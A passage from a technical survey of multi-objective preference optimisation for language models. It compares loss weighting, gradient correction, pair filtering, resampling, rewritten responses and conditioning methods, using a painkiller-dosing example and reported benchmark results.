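and then applies them to the original gradients, giving the update p1·g1 + p2·g2. The calculation of the coefficients is thus "decoupled" from the update. An objective gets a larger coefficient if its loss is high relative to the length of its gradient. The ratio L/‖g‖ is a rough estimate of how far the parameters are from that objective's optimum, so the method favours objectives that still have a long way to go.

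On a single conflicting pair, MGDA-Decoupled matches plain MGDA only at u = 0, where the two losses are equal and the update is zero. Away from 0, it favours the objective with the higher loss and pulls u back towards 0. At u = 1 the pull is 0.34, compared with 0.23 for equal weights (derived here), so MGDA-Decoupled holds the pair at the reference model more firmly. The pull also raises one of the losses, so MGDA's guarantee of never hurting an objective is lost once the coefficients apply to gradients of a different length.

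Yang, Yuan and Yang (2026), in *Collaborative Personalized Preference Alignment for LLMs under Data Deficiency*, deliberately give up that guarantee. The objective with the largest weighted loss must not get worse, but the others may worsen by a limited amount.

#### The toy problem

The two-parameter problem was designed to show the effect of gradient length. The first loss is bowl-shaped, with its minimum at (0, 1). The second is zero on a circle of radius 1 that passes through this point, and rises steeply on either side of the circle. MGDA-Decoupled came within 0.01 of the shared optimum in 265 steps, compared with 319 for MGDA with unit-length gradients, 823 for GroupDRO and 1,201 for equal weights.

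Plain MGDA never arrived because it almost stopped moving once it reached the circle, where the first loss was still high. The second gradient was close to zero there, and MGDA gave it nearly all the weight, which made the average of the two gradients very short. MGDA-Decoupled instead starts with a coefficient of 0.91 on the first loss (derived here).

The problem measures how quickly a method converges and involves no final trade-off, because one point minimises both losses. No such point exists when the two objectives give a pair opposite labels.

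#### Results on UltraFeedback

Vári-Kakas and colleagues then trained Gemma-2-2b-it and Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct for instruction-following, honesty, helpfulness and truthfulness. They used UltraFeedback, which has four responses per prompt, each scored from 1 to 5 on every objective. They formed all six pairs of responses for each prompt and kept a pair for an objective if the two responses had different scores on it. They used 49,000 prompts for training and 15,000 for testing, and set β to 0.5 because lower values made training unstable.

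GPT-4o compared each model's answers with the response that had the highest total score in the dataset. The table gives the share of wins minus the share of losses for overall quality, in percentage points. "Summed scores" means ordinary DPO with one overall label, taken from the total of the four scores.

| Method | Gemma-2-2b-it | Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 13.8 | −64.1 |
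| Summed scores | 14.6 | −62.3 |
| Equal weights | 14.8 | −60.1 |
| GroupDRO | 15.3 | −60.9 |
| MGDA, unit-length gradients | 14.4 | −60.1 |
| MGDA-Decoupled | 16.0 | −59.4 |

MGDA-Decoupled came first on both models, but only 1.2 and 0.7 points ahead of equal weights. On the separate objectives, its lead was 0.3 to 0.7 points for Gemma and 0.3 to 1.4 points for Qwen. Vári-Kakas and colleagues take its lead on every objective as a sign that it got closer to the Pareto front. These eight wins are weaker evidence than they may seem, because one judge rated the same answers on four related qualities.

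The paper reports tests of each method against the starting model, but not against equal weights. On Gemma, only MGDA-Decoupled's improvement in overall quality was statistically significant. GroupDRO's 1.5-point improvement was not, so a 1.2-point gap between two trained models probably isn't either.

Vári-Kakas and colleagues give several reasons for the small differences. The starting models had already gone through instruction tuning, the four objectives are closely related, and their datasets contain many of the same pairs. With a large β, DPO also pulls every objective towards the reference model. The overlap alone is a sufficient reason, because there is nothing to correct when the labels agree, and helpfulness agrees with each of the other objectives on most UltraFeedback pairs. BeaverTails, where most pairs conflict, would have been a harder test.

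### Memory, time and well-tuned weights

The weighted DPO loss adds the two losses first, so it needs only one backward pass, the computation that produces a gradient. Gradient correction needs one backward pass per objective and has to store each gradient separately. For a model with 4 billion parameters in 16-bit precision, each stored gradient takes 8 gigabytes, so four objectives need 32 gigabytes (derived here). Li and colleagues considered this too much memory and computed their coefficients from the last layer's gradients alone. With two labels on a shared pair, the extra time is moderate because both losses use the same response probabilities. If a backward pass takes about twice as long as a forward pass, a second one makes a DPO step about 50% longer (derived here).

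Choosing the coefficients adds little further computation when there are few objectives. Two objectives need only three dot products, and Vári-Kakas and colleagues found the added computation negligible with four. MGDA's computation grows with the number of parameters and the square of the number of objectives, which is why *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (2025) calls it prohibitive. For many objectives, Liu and colleagues suggest computing separate gradients for only a random few at each step. *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization* avoids the extra passes by using gradients with respect to a representation that the tasks share.

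Research on multi-task learning raises doubts about whether correcting the gradients is worth the extra computation. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, found that simply adding the losses, with standard regularisation, matched or beat more complex methods. They suggest that the complex methods work partly as regularisation. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022) reports that well-chosen fixed weights matched such methods on language and vision tasks, and that earlier comparisons had used poorly tuned baselines. But searching for good weights also takes a lot of computation, so a method that found them in a single run would still save time.

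The usual theoretical argument for gradient correction is that fixed weights can't reach every point on a Pareto front that bends inwards. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) studies this limitation, but in some of the experiments it surveys, fixed weights did as well or better. The argument doesn't apply to a conflicting pair. The pair's two DPO losses always satisfy e^(−L1) + e^(−L2) = 1, which describes a front that bends outwards, and fixed weights reach every point on it because u = ln(w1/w2) can take any value (derived here).

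## Changing the pairs: filtering, new responses and decoupled pairs

Loss weights and gradient correction can move the painkiller pair along its front but not beyond it, because e^(−L1) + e^(−L2) always equals 1. A developer who wants both losses to fall has to train on different pairs. The easiest way is to drop the conflicting pairs. Developers can also sample more responses and form new pairs, write a response that beats both old ones, or collect separate pairs for each objective.

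### What a third response changes

Suppose someone writes a third answer, c, to the painkiller question. It tells the user not to raise the dose on their own, explains why painkillers lose their effect, and lists what a doctor could prescribe instead and what to say on the phone. If c is more helpful than the dosing schedule a and more harmless than the warning b, then it is better than both on both objectives, because a is more helpful than b and b is more harmless than a.

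Helpfulness can now train on "c over a" and harmlessness on "c over b". Let g_a, g_b and g_c be the gradients of the three log-probabilities. At the first step, the two labels push along g_c − g_a and g_c − g_b, whose dot product is

(g_c − g_a)·(g_c − g_b) = ‖g_c‖² − g_c·g_b − g_a·g_c + g_a·g_b

If the three gradients are at right angles to each other and all have length ℓ, the dot product of the two differences is ℓ². Each difference has length √2·ℓ, so the cosine of the angle between the two steps is ℓ²/(2ℓ²) = ½. The cosine was −1 on the original pair, so the angle has fallen from 180 to 60 degrees (derived here).

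The cosine is still ½ if all three inner products equal some positive value s instead of zero. The dot product of the differences is then ℓ² − s, and the squared length of each difference is 2(ℓ² − s).

In general, g_a, g_b and g_c are the corners of a triangle, and the angle between the two steps is the angle at g_c. It is larger than 90 degrees if g_c lies inside the sphere whose diameter runs from g_a to g_b. If g_c is the midpoint between them, the cosine is −1 again and no small step lowers both losses (derived here). An answer that just joins half of the schedule to half of the warning might come close to this midpoint.

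The choice of comparisons matters too. With gradients at right angles and of equal length, the options are (derived here):

| Helpfulness trains on | Harmlessness trains on | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | b over a | −1 |
| c over a | d over b | 0 |
| c over a | c over b | ½ |
| c over a, c over b | c over a, c over b | 1 |

The design with a cosine of 0 uses a fourth response, d, that is more harmless than b, while c only has to be more helpful than a. Li and colleagues suggest this design but haven't tested it, and they expect it to work less well than using one response that is better on both objectives. It also offers less protection than a cosine of 0 might suggest. If c were a more detailed dosing schedule, the model would learn to give more dangerous answers, and the harmlessness loss on "d over b" would be unaffected.

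### Filtering: keeping the pairs that agree

Dropping the conflicting pairs requires no new responses, but the developer has to know which pairs conflict. Zhang and colleagues developed a method for datasets in which annotators judged each pair by only one aspect of quality, such as honesty, so the labels don't show whether the other aspects favour the same response.

They start from a loss called DFPO, for direct fine-grained preference optimisation. For a pair with a label from one of κ aspects, the loss is

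L = −log σ(κ·u + PD)

Here u is the margin of the preferred response over the rejected one. PD, the preference divergence, is minus the sum of the reward gaps on the other aspects, so it is positive if those aspects together favour the rejected response. With two aspects and a reward gap of m on the other aspect, the loss is −log σ(2u − m), which is the MODPO loss with w = 0.5 (derived here).

Zhang and colleagues then select the pairs with the lowest PD for ordinary DPO. To estimate the gaps on pairs labelled for other aspects, they train a small reward model on each aspect's labels, and they limit every gap to between −1 and 1. They also balance the training pairs by length and add a length penalty to stop the reward models from favouring long responses. The painkiller pair has a positive PD whether its label is for helpfulness or harmlessness, so it would be among the first pairs removed.

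A theorem supports this choice. It assumes that all rewards lie between 0 and R. It also assumes that, after training on the selected pairs, the model's largest margin on them exceeds an upper limit on its average margin on the remaining pairs by at least 2(κ − 1)R/κ, which is 1.5R for four aspects. Under these assumptions, selecting the pairs with the lowest PD minimises both a lower and an upper bound on the DFPO loss over the whole dataset. However, a selection with the best bounds need not have the lowest loss. The theorem also treats the limits on the margins as fixed, although they depend on which pairs the model trains on.

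The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback. The win rates are against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2, and the GPU hours include the time spent selecting pairs.

| Method | Share of pairs | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on every pair | 100% | 15.18% | 21.14% | 33.6 |
| DFPO on every pair | 100% | 19.42% | 24.73% | 42.1 |
| DPO, random selection | 30% | 14.72% | 19.56% | 10.1 |
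| DPO, selection by one general reward model | 30% | 19.64% | 23.34% | 16.2 |
| DPO, selection by PD | 30% | 21.00% | 26.11% | 18.6 |

Training on the 30% of pairs selected by PD beat training on all of them and took little more than half the time. But most of the gain in win rate over random selection (4.92 of 6.28 points) came from the general reward model, which was trained on the labels of all aspects together. Much of the benefit therefore came from keeping pairs whose labels agreed with a reward model's scores, and a smaller part came from comparing separate aspects.

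Selecting pairs by PD improved robustness more. When Zhang and colleagues raised the level of conflict in the data from 10% to 30%, the length-controlled win rate of DPO trained on every pair fell from 21.14% to 16.44%. With PD selection, it fell only from 26.11% to 24.71%. They also reversed the rule and trained on the pairs with the highest PD, which made the model worse than it was before DPO.

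All these scores measure overall quality, so they don't show whether each aspect improved. A developer who cares about both helpfulness and harmlessness would need to measure each separately.

### Resampling: building new agreeing pairs

Filtering can discard a lot of information about helpfulness, as Xu and colleagues found when they trained only on pairs whose preferred response was better on both objectives. Their method, Reward Consistency Sampling (RCS), makes up for the discarded pairs with new ones. For each prompt, it works as follows:

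1. Sample eight new responses and add the two original ones.
2. Score all ten on every objective. By default the scores come from models trained with DPO on one objective each, so no separate reward models are necessary.
3. Find all pairs in which one response is better on every objective.
4. From these, choose the pair with the largest gap on the objective that the developer is currently training.

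With ten responses, two objectives will almost certainly agree on at least one pair. They disagree on every pair only if one ranking is the exact reverse of the other. If the rankings were independent, the probability of this would be 1 in 3.6 million (derived here). Real objectives can be negatively related, but Xu and colleagues found an agreeing pair for every prompt with two objectives. With three objectives, 30 prompts had none.

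They first trained a Llama-3 model for harmlessness and then for helpfulness on 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, measured harmlessness on harmful requests. For ordinary instructions, GPT-4o compared the trained model's answers with those the model gave before any preference training.

| Pairs for the second stage | Harmless rate | Helpfulness win rate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
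| None | 90.38% | 35.90% | 63.14% |
| Original helpfulness pairs | 56.53% | 72.29% | 64.41% |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness pairs merged | 76.53% | 63.72% | 70.13% |
| New responses, best against worst average reward | 74.57% | 66.88% | 70.73% |
| RCS | 84.42% | 71.13% | 77.78% |

Xu and colleagues summarise this as an average improvement of 13.37% across the harmless rate and the helpfulness win rate. The figure is the difference, in percentage points, between the average of the two measures with RCS and with the original pairs. All of the gain came from the harmless rate, which rose by 27.89 points, while the helpfulness win rate fell by 1.16. On HelpSteer2, where both measures improved, the average rose by 7.76 points.

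RCS did 7.05 points better on average than pairing the responses with the best and worst average rewards. That method also uses new samples, but it allows pairs in which the preferred response is less harmless than the rejected one, so new responses alone don't explain the gain.

An ablation on HelpSteer2 tests the two selection rules separately. Choosing the pair with the largest helpfulness gap, without requiring agreement, gave a harmless rate of 70.00% and a helpfulness win rate of 69.56%. Choosing an agreeing pair at random gave a harmless rate of 86.73% and a win rate of 55.04%. RCS, which combines the two rules, gave 84.15% and 62.85%. Requiring agreement therefore reduces helpfulness, and adding the largest-gap rule recovers part of the loss.

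An agreeing pair may also leave out the comparison on which the objectives disagree. For the painkiller prompt, RCS could pair a clear warning with a vague and slightly riskier one. Training on this pair would improve the model's warnings, but the pair doesn't compare a warning with a dosing schedule. Unless other pairs affect that choice, the model's preference stays as it was in the reference model. Leaving it unchanged works well if the reference model is already safe, as it was in Xu and colleagues' experiment.

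### SIPO: writing a response that beats both

Li and colleagues' method, SIPO, tries to produce the response c from the triangle above. They call it a Pareto-optimal response, although it only has to beat the two originals and needn't be the best possible answer. They train one DPO model per objective and use these models in three stages:

1. **Sampling.** The models answer each prompt together under six different weightings. A method called MOD combines their scores for the next token at every step.
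2. **Refinement.** The models review each answer, suggest improvements on both objectives, and rewrite it.
3. **Filtering.** The reward implied by each DPO model, and by mixtures of them, must be higher for the new answer than for both originals. If several answers pass, the one with the highest average reward becomes c.

The models then train on "c over a" and "c over b", with a likelihood term for c. In one published example, a user asks how the United States should stop people on welfare from having children. The original answer proposes better services and financial incentives to delay having children. The rewrite follows a request in the review for a less judgmental tone. It opens with the statement that people have a right to make their own reproductive choices, but the rest, including the incentives, is almost unchanged. The likelihood term is useful because two answers this similar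 have similar gradients, so DPO could easily lower the probability of both.

The three stages turned 2,500 conflicting pairs in BeaverTails into 2,102 new responses that passed the filter, and 582 pairs in HelpSteer into 369. Separate reward models rated the new responses less favourably than the filter did. On HelpSteer, the new responses scored higher on both correctness and verbosity than the original responses preferred for each. On BeaverTails, they were much more harmless, but on average scored 0.4 lower on helpfulness than the original responses preferred for helpfulness. Many of them were therefore probably not better than both originals, so the cosine of ½ describes an ideal case.

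The trained models still improved. SIPO had a better Pareto front than MODPO, DPO soups and the weighted DPO loss on both datasets, and Li and colleagues report average gains on BeaverTails of 2.1 in the helpfulness reward and 3.0 in the harmlessness reward. MOD is harder to beat, because SIPO also uses it to generate the final answers and MOD alone beat all the DPO-based baselines. SIPO also beat MOD, by more on BeaverTails than on HelpSteer.

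Removing the filter hurt performance more than removing the refinement stage. Without the filter, SIPO sometimes did worse on HelpSteer than MOD with no further training. Li and colleagues also replaced the conflicting pairs with non-conflicting ones. SIPO then brought no improvement, which suggests that its gains come from resolving conflicts and not just from extra training on new responses.

They also tested other comparisons. Suppose that, for one objective, w is the preferred original response and l the rejected one. Training only on "c over w" matched SIPO on BeaverTails but did worse on HelpSteer, possibly because the model forgot that w is better than l. The arithmetic supports this explanation. If the gradients are at right angles, "c over w" lowers the probability of w and leaves that of l unchanged, so w becomes less likely relative to l. Adding "c over l" lowers both probabilities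 equally (derived here).

### Decoupled pairs: varying one objective at a time

Resampling and SIPO look for responses that are better on both objectives. Decoupled pairs instead teach each objective separately. For example, a helpfulness pair could be two equally safe answers, one clear and one vague. A harmlessness pair could be two equally informative answers, one of which leaves out an important caution.

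Training the earlier two-feature model on pairs with features (4, 1) made it prefer the less safe response on the test pair (−1, 3). If these pairs are replaced with equal numbers of helpfulness pairs (4, 0) and harmlessness pairs (0, 1), each objective has its own margin, so learning helpfulness no longer reduces the gradient for harmlessness. When the helpfulness margin reaches 4, the harmlessness weight is 1.22, and the margin on the test pair is +2.66 instead of −0.235 (derived here). The model still learns harmlessness more slowly, but helpfulness no longer dominates.

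Early work separated the two objectives in the labels. For Safe RLHF in 2023, Dai and colleagues had annotators rank responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and used the rankings to train a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harmlessness. They then used reinforcement learning, which trains on new responses, to raise the reward while limiting the cost. DPO with the same labels trains only on the two recorded responses, so separating the labels doesn't separate the gradients.

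A more recent method separates the responses as well. Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026), in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, wanted to teach models both to choose a good strategy for a maths problem and to carry it out well. A flawed attempt at a good strategy can lose to a careful attempt at a bad one, and the label doesn't show which lesson to learn. They prompted a model to solve each of 450 problems with eight strategies, such as working backwards or checking each result, and had another language model score the solutions. Training then had two phases:

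- **Strategy.** The solution with the best score beats each of the seven others, which gives 3,150 pairs.
- **Execution.** Both solutions are meant to use the same strategy, typically a first attempt and a corrected version. This gives 2,680 pairs.

Using only pairs that include the best solution changes what the strategy phase teaches. If training used all 28 pairs for a problem, the second-best solution would win six comparisons and lose one. With gradients at right angles, the first step would therefore push it up by 5 units and the best solution by 7. With only the seven pairs, the first step pushes the best solution up by 7 and each of the others down by 1 (derived here). The labels in the larger set are consistent with a single ranking, although Mohsin and colleagues describe the set as conflicting. However, training on the larger set also rewards strategies that are good but not the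 best.

On DeepMath, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model solved 64.2% of problems before training, 66.1% after the strategy phase and 69.8% after both phases. Ordinary DPO with binary labels reached 65.3%. Across seven models and three benchmarks, the strategy phase alone raised each model's average by only 0.2 to 0.9 points.

These results are weak evidence for decoupling, because the pairs aren't as separate as the method's description suggests. In the strategy phase, the winner is the solution with the best score, which also depends on execution. In the execution phase, 1,989 of the 2,680 pairs compare two first attempts. The model made only one first attempt per strategy, so these pairs must compare different strategies (derived here). The dataset statistics confirm this: the most frequent pairings combine strategies such as numerical and step-by-step reasoning. The comparison with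 ordinary DPO also changes the labels and adds corrected solutions, so it can't isolate the effect of separate pairs.

### Why removing conflicting pairs can also hurt

*Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* presents evidence against filtering. Its method, OGC-DPO, did worse in all nine settings when non-conflicting pairs replaced the conflicting ones. Zhang and colleagues, however, found that models improve when trained without conflicting pairs.

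OGC-DPO chooses which labels to collect. In each of six rounds, the current model writes three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gives 3,000 possible pairs, and the budget covers 300 labels. After a random first round, the method selects labels predicted to contradict the model's current preference, provided the pair's gradient differs from those already covered for that objective. Labels for each objective are collected separately, so a pair can have a helpfulness label but no harmlessness label.

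This rule favours conflicting pairs. Suppose response a has an expected probability of 0.9 of being labelled more helpful and 0.1 of being labelled more harmless. The probability the model gives to a must then differ from at least one of these by at least 0.4. On an agreeing pair, the difference can shrink to zero for both objectives. Conflicting pairs made up 50–60% of the pairs OGC-DPO selected on PKU-SafeRLHF, 29–44% on UltraFeedback and 58–80% on HelpSteer.

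The two findings can both be true because the conflicts have different causes. Zhang and colleagues combined aspects that should be compatible and attributed most conflicts to faulty labels, so their filter removed many mistakes. In the OGC-DPO experiments, the same reward models provided the labels and scored the trained models. A label could favour the lower-reward response by chance, but usually only when the two rewards were close, so a clear conflict reflected a real difference on the measures used for evaluation.

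The supply of pairs also differed. Zhang and colleagues had pairs to spare, since discarding 70% of UltraFeedback at random lowered the win rate by less than half a point. OGC-DPO had 300 labels per round, so for each conflicting pair it skipped, it had to label one that it had ranked as less informative.

Finally, conflict says nothing about the size of the gaps. OGC-DPO's published examples include these pairs, built from answers by the trained models. The gaps are the reward of the first answer minus that of the second:

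| Request | First answer | Second answer | Helpfulness gap | Harmlessness gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A senator's home address | Gives a supposed address | Declines | +10.09 | −45.38 |
| Help with a phishing website | Refuses, offers help with a legitimate site | Refuses | +16.87 | −6.19 |
| "Safe" emotional manipulation | Refuses | Refuses, in other words | +1.98 | −2.62 |

All three pairs conflict, so a filter based only on the labels would remove them all. But the phishing pair is useful because its first answer is much more helpful and still refuses the harmful request. With only a helpfulness label, DPO trains the model towards that answer. If the pair also had a harmlessness label and the weights were equal, the effects of the two labels would cancel at the first step. The model would learn almost nothing from the manipulation pair with either label.

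A developer could therefore judge pairs by their gaps. Adding the two gaps with equal weights would favour the first answer on phishing, reject the address, and leave the two refusals nearly tied. The reward models would need comparable scales, and each pair would again have one overall label, with the disadvantages described earlier.

OGC-DPO had the highest average reward in all nine settings, but on HelpSteer its lead over random selection was only 0.09 to 0.29 points on a scale of 100. The reported uncertainty covers repeated evaluation but not repeated training, so differences this small could disappear in another training run. The experiment also compares well-chosen conflicting pairs with their replacements, so it doesn't show that conflicting pairs picked at random would help.

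Strict filtering gets harder as objectives are added. If the labels from five objectives were independent and equally likely to favour either response, all five would match in only one pair in 16 on average (derived here). Real objectives are usually related, but requiring all the labels to match can still exclude most of the available pairs.

### When no response satisfies both objectives

Sometimes no better response exists. If one objective rewards longer responses and the other rewards shorter ones, they disagree on every pair whose responses differ in length, and no third response can beat both originals on both objectives. In other cases the information itself is harmful. If a user asks for a senator's home address, a full answer has to include the address, which violates the senator's privacy.

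How a developer defines the objectives can also affect whether a better response exists. An answer that suggests safer options but gives no dosing schedule can win on helpfulness if helpfulness means helping the painkiller user deal with the pain, but not if it means providing the schedule. Developers could therefore resolve some conflicts by rewriting the annotators' instructions, without changing the training method.

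SIPO found no suitable response for 16% of the conflicting BeaverTails pairs and 37% of the HelpSteer pairs (derived here). This is weak evidence that none exists, because a stronger model or a less strict filter might have found one. As models improve, though, their answers come closer to the limit of what is possible on both objectives, and better ones become harder to find. Li and colleagues ran only one round and leave open whether the method would keep finding suitable responses over several rounds.

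If a real trade-off between the objectives remains, a developer can settle it through an overall label or the loss weights. Filtering the pair out also amounts to a decision, because the trained model's preference between the two responses then depends on the reference model and on what it learns from the other pairs.

Decoupled pairs don't avoid the decision either. In the two-feature example, a conflicting pair (4, −1) has a margin equal to the helpfulness margin minus the harmlessness margin. With long training on the separate pairs, this difference approaches

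ln(16·w1/w2)

where 16 is the squared ratio of the two feature sizes (derived here). At equal weights, the value is 2.77 in favour of the more helpful response, even though training never included a pair that set the two objectives against each other. To bring it to 0, the developer would have to give harmlessness a weight of 0.94. Without a few conflicting pairs to test the model on, the developer would have no way of knowing this.

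## Separating the objectives by condition, training stage or parameters

A developer can keep both labels on the painkiller pair if something other than the responses separates the objectives. The developer can use a condition, such as a word in the prompt, to indicate which objective applies, train the model on one objective after the other, or give each objective its own parameters.

### One pair, two margins

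If the developer adds the word "helpful" or "harmless" to the painkiller prompt, the model can give the dosing schedule a and the warning b different probabilities under each word. The pair then has two margins, u1 under "helpful" and u2 under "harmless". The helpfulness loss is −log σ(u1) and the harmlessness loss is −log σ(−u2). Both losses approach zero as u1 rises and u2 falls, but they cannot both approach zero when the labels share one margin.

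How quickly this happens depends on how differently the model treats the two prompts. Let v1 and v2 be the directions in which the two margins rise fastest. With equal weights, the first step moves along v1 − v2, and for a small step (derived here)

change in u1 ∝ ‖v1‖² − v1·v2

change in u2 ∝ v1·v2 − ‖v2‖²

These formulas have the same form as those for gradient entanglement between two responses. If v1 and v2 are equally long and have a cosine of 0.9, each margin moves only a tenth as far as it would if they were at right angles. If the added word has no effect on the model, the cosine is 1 and neither margin moves. With a cosine of 0.9, training on the helpfulness label alone would raise u2 by 0.9 times as much as u1, so the condition protects harmlessness only if the training data also includes the harmlessness label.

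### MCDPO: a win or loss on each objective as the condition

MCDPO, which Jang and colleagues designed to resolve the reward conflicts hidden in overall labels, gives an image generator an outcome vector γ. The vector has one entry per objective: +1 if a wins, −1 if it loses and 0 for a tie. The painkiller pair would have γ = (+1, −1). With u(γ) for the margin under condition γ, the loss is

L = −log σ(u(γ)) − log σ(−u(−γ))

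The first term trains the model to prefer a when the condition is "wins on helpfulness, loses on harmlessness". The second trains it to prefer b under the opposite condition. Swapping a and b only swaps the two terms, so the overall human choice matters only as one entry in the vector (derived here).

If the condition had no effect on the model, the two terms would add up to the equal-weight loss on a conflicting pair, and u would stay at 0. The layers that take γ as input have no effect at first, so Jang and colleagues begin with a warm-up stage that trains only these layers, on preferred images.

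MCDPO removes the conflict between the objectives but brings back the risk that one dominates the other. In the earlier two-feature model, the conditional margin would be γ1·θ1·f1 + γ2·θ2·f2. A conflicting pair with features (4, −1) then has the margin 4θ1 + θ2, the same as an agreeing pair with features (4, 1), so helpfulness dominates in both (derived here).

Reward dropout counters this by randomly setting entries of γ to 0. When the helpfulness entry is 0, the margin in the example is θ2 alone, so the model keeps learning harmlessness. In the image experiments, a dropout rate of 0.1 was enough to bring the win rate on CLIP score back to 55.6%, close to its level at the default rate.

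Jang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with several methods on equal amounts of data, 18% of Pick-a-Pic v2. The table gives win rates against the original model, averaged over six metrics:

| Method | Training pairs | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| MCDPO | Random | 81.4% |
| DPO | Without conflict | 78.7% |
| MCDPO | Conflicting | 77.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning with the outcome vector | Not specified | 73.2% |
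| DPO | Random | 66.7% |
| DPO | Conflicting | 59.0% |

(The published average for MCDPO on random pairs is 81.1%, but the six win rates average 81.4%.)

MCDPO trained only on conflicting pairs beat standard DPO on random pairs by 10.3 points. Part of this lead comes from extra information, because the outcome vector includes four automatic scores that standard DPO doesn't use and that are also among the six test metrics. On the two metrics that MCDPO didn't train on, it led by 11.4 and 6.2 points, so the improvement extends beyond the scores it was trained on. Still, supervised fine-tuning with the same vector beat standard DPO by 6.5 points, and DPO on pairs without conflict came within 3 points of full MCDPO.

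At run time, the user chooses which objectives should win. The sampling procedure then steers the image away from what the model would draw under "lose" and towards what it would draw under "win". Asking only for aesthetics gave a win rate of 95.8% on aesthetics but 49.3% on CLIP score. Asking only for CLIP score raised its win rate to 59.0%, below the 60.4% of standard DPO, so the objectives still interfere with each other in the shared network. MCDPO's implied rewards agreed with the labels on only 55.0% to 66.2% of pairs, depending on the objective, compared with 50% for guessing.

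Most users will want every objective to win. Under this "all win" condition, Jang and colleagues' formula makes the model's reward a weighted sum of the separate rewards, just as with an overall label. The trade-off on the painkiller pair therefore returns when the user asks for both objectives (derived here), so the benefit has to come from new outputs that are good in both respects. Such outputs do seem to exist for images, because the model trained only on conflicting pairs did well under the "all win" condition without having seen it in training.

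A wrong condition is a bigger problem for safety than for images. The symmetric loss is designed to teach the model what to produce when an objective should lose. In a language model, setting the condition to "loses on harmlessness" would reliably produce the dosing schedule, so the developer would have to stop users from setting that entry themselves.

### Reversing a pair under a rewritten prompt

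An ordinary prompt can also serve as the condition. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis* (BPS), use responses that fail the given prompt but would suit a similar one. Suppose a prompt asks for exactly two bullet points and the model writes three good ones. A corrected response is better under this prompt, but the original is better under a prompt that asks for three. BPS trains on both comparisons with standard DPO.

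Wang and colleagues had Qwen3-4B write the responses and the corrections. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the second prompts and checked that the preference reversed. This produced 1,443 ordinary pairs and 282 reversed ones. They tested the trained models on 146 other response pairs, each under both prompts. The margins below are averages per token, relative to the reference model.

| Training data | Correct order, original prompt | Margin | Correct order, rewritten prompt | Margin |
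|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 99.3% | 0.541 | 6.8% | −0.349 |
| Plus 282 duplicates | 99.3% | 0.517 | 6.8% | −0.334 |
| Plus 282 pairs with mechanically changed prompts | 95.9% | 0.213 | 32.9% | −0.057 |
| Plus 282 BPS pairs | 100.0% | 0.293 | 62.3% | 0.011 |

The first row measures how much training on one set of prompts affects another. Training on the original prompts moved the margin under the rewritten prompts in the wrong direction, by 65% as much as it moved the margin under the original prompts (derived here). Wang and colleagues say that forward pairs affect other prompts because all prompts share the same parameters.

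BPS stopped this spread but didn't fully teach the reversed preference. Under the rewritten prompts, the average margin was only 0.011, so the model's preference was about the same as the reference model's. The margin under the original prompts also shrank by almost half. Poor labels are an unlikely explanation, since in a blind check of 200 rewritten prompts, the majority of human annotators agreed with the reversed preference in 99.0% of cases. Raising the number of reversed pairs per ordinary pair from 0.195 to 0.30 lowered the average score on the instruction-following benchmark IFBench from 35.46 to 32.82, below the 34.39 from training without reversed pairs.

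The spread also affected the models' own answers. On Multi-IF, a benchmark of conversations in eight languages, the third-turn score was 69.45 before training, 66.14 after training on the ordinary pairs and 70.48 with BPS.

A user of a BPS model supplies only a normal prompt. The method does need a realistic prompt for which the other response is right, and it excludes unsafe responses from the reversed pairs. For the painkiller pair, a hospital doctor's request for the usual dosing schedule might qualify. But anyone can claim to be a doctor, and if the claim is false, the model would apply the wrong ranking.

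### Weights as the condition

The condition can also be a set of weights. *COS-DPO*, by Ren, Xiao and colleagues, trains one model on the weighted DPO loss, drawing new weights at random throughout training. Unlike λ-DPO, which also draws random weights, COS-DPO gives the weights to the model as an input. Small networks turn the weights into a mask on eight trainable vectors, which the model reads before the prompt.

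Each weighting now has its own margin, which converges to ln(w1/w2) on a conflicting pair. With enough capacity, the model would learn a margin of 1.386 for weights of 0.8 and 0.2, 0 for equal weights and −1.386 for 0.2 and 0.8, all from the same painkiller pair (derived here). Separately trained models would reach the same margins. COS-DPO therefore saves training runs and lets the user choose the weights after training, but it doesn't improve the trade-off between the objectives.

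Ren and colleagues tested it on PKU-SafeRLHF with eleven weightings. They measured hypervolume, the area that a front covers relative to a fixed poor result:

| Method | GPT-2, hypervolume | GPT-2, hours | Alpaca-7B, hypervolume | Alpaca-7B, hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model per weighting | 0.1767 | 4.2 | 0.1687 | 26.2 |
| DPO soups | 0.1840 | 0.8 | 0.1427 | 4.8 |
| COS-DPO | 0.1942 | 0.4 | 0.1689 | 2.4 |

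COS-DPO took less than a tenth of the time needed to train separate models, but the quality of its fronts is less impressive. Ren and colleagues calculated hypervolumes from DPO losses, and an untrained model, with a loss of 0.693 on both objectives, already has a hypervolume of 0.166 (derived here). For Alpaca-7B, neither COS-DPO nor the separate models did much better than that, and DPO soups did worse. The losses also don't show how the answers changed.

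The user can also adjust β after training by mixing the trained model's scores with the reference model's. Ren and colleagues demonstrated this on a search-ranking task.

Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, write the objectives' weights into the prompt as text. At each step, their method, MO-ODPO, draws a set of weights, and the current model writes two responses to the prompt containing them. Reward models score both responses, the one with the higher weighted total becomes the preferred response, and the model takes a DPO step on the pair.

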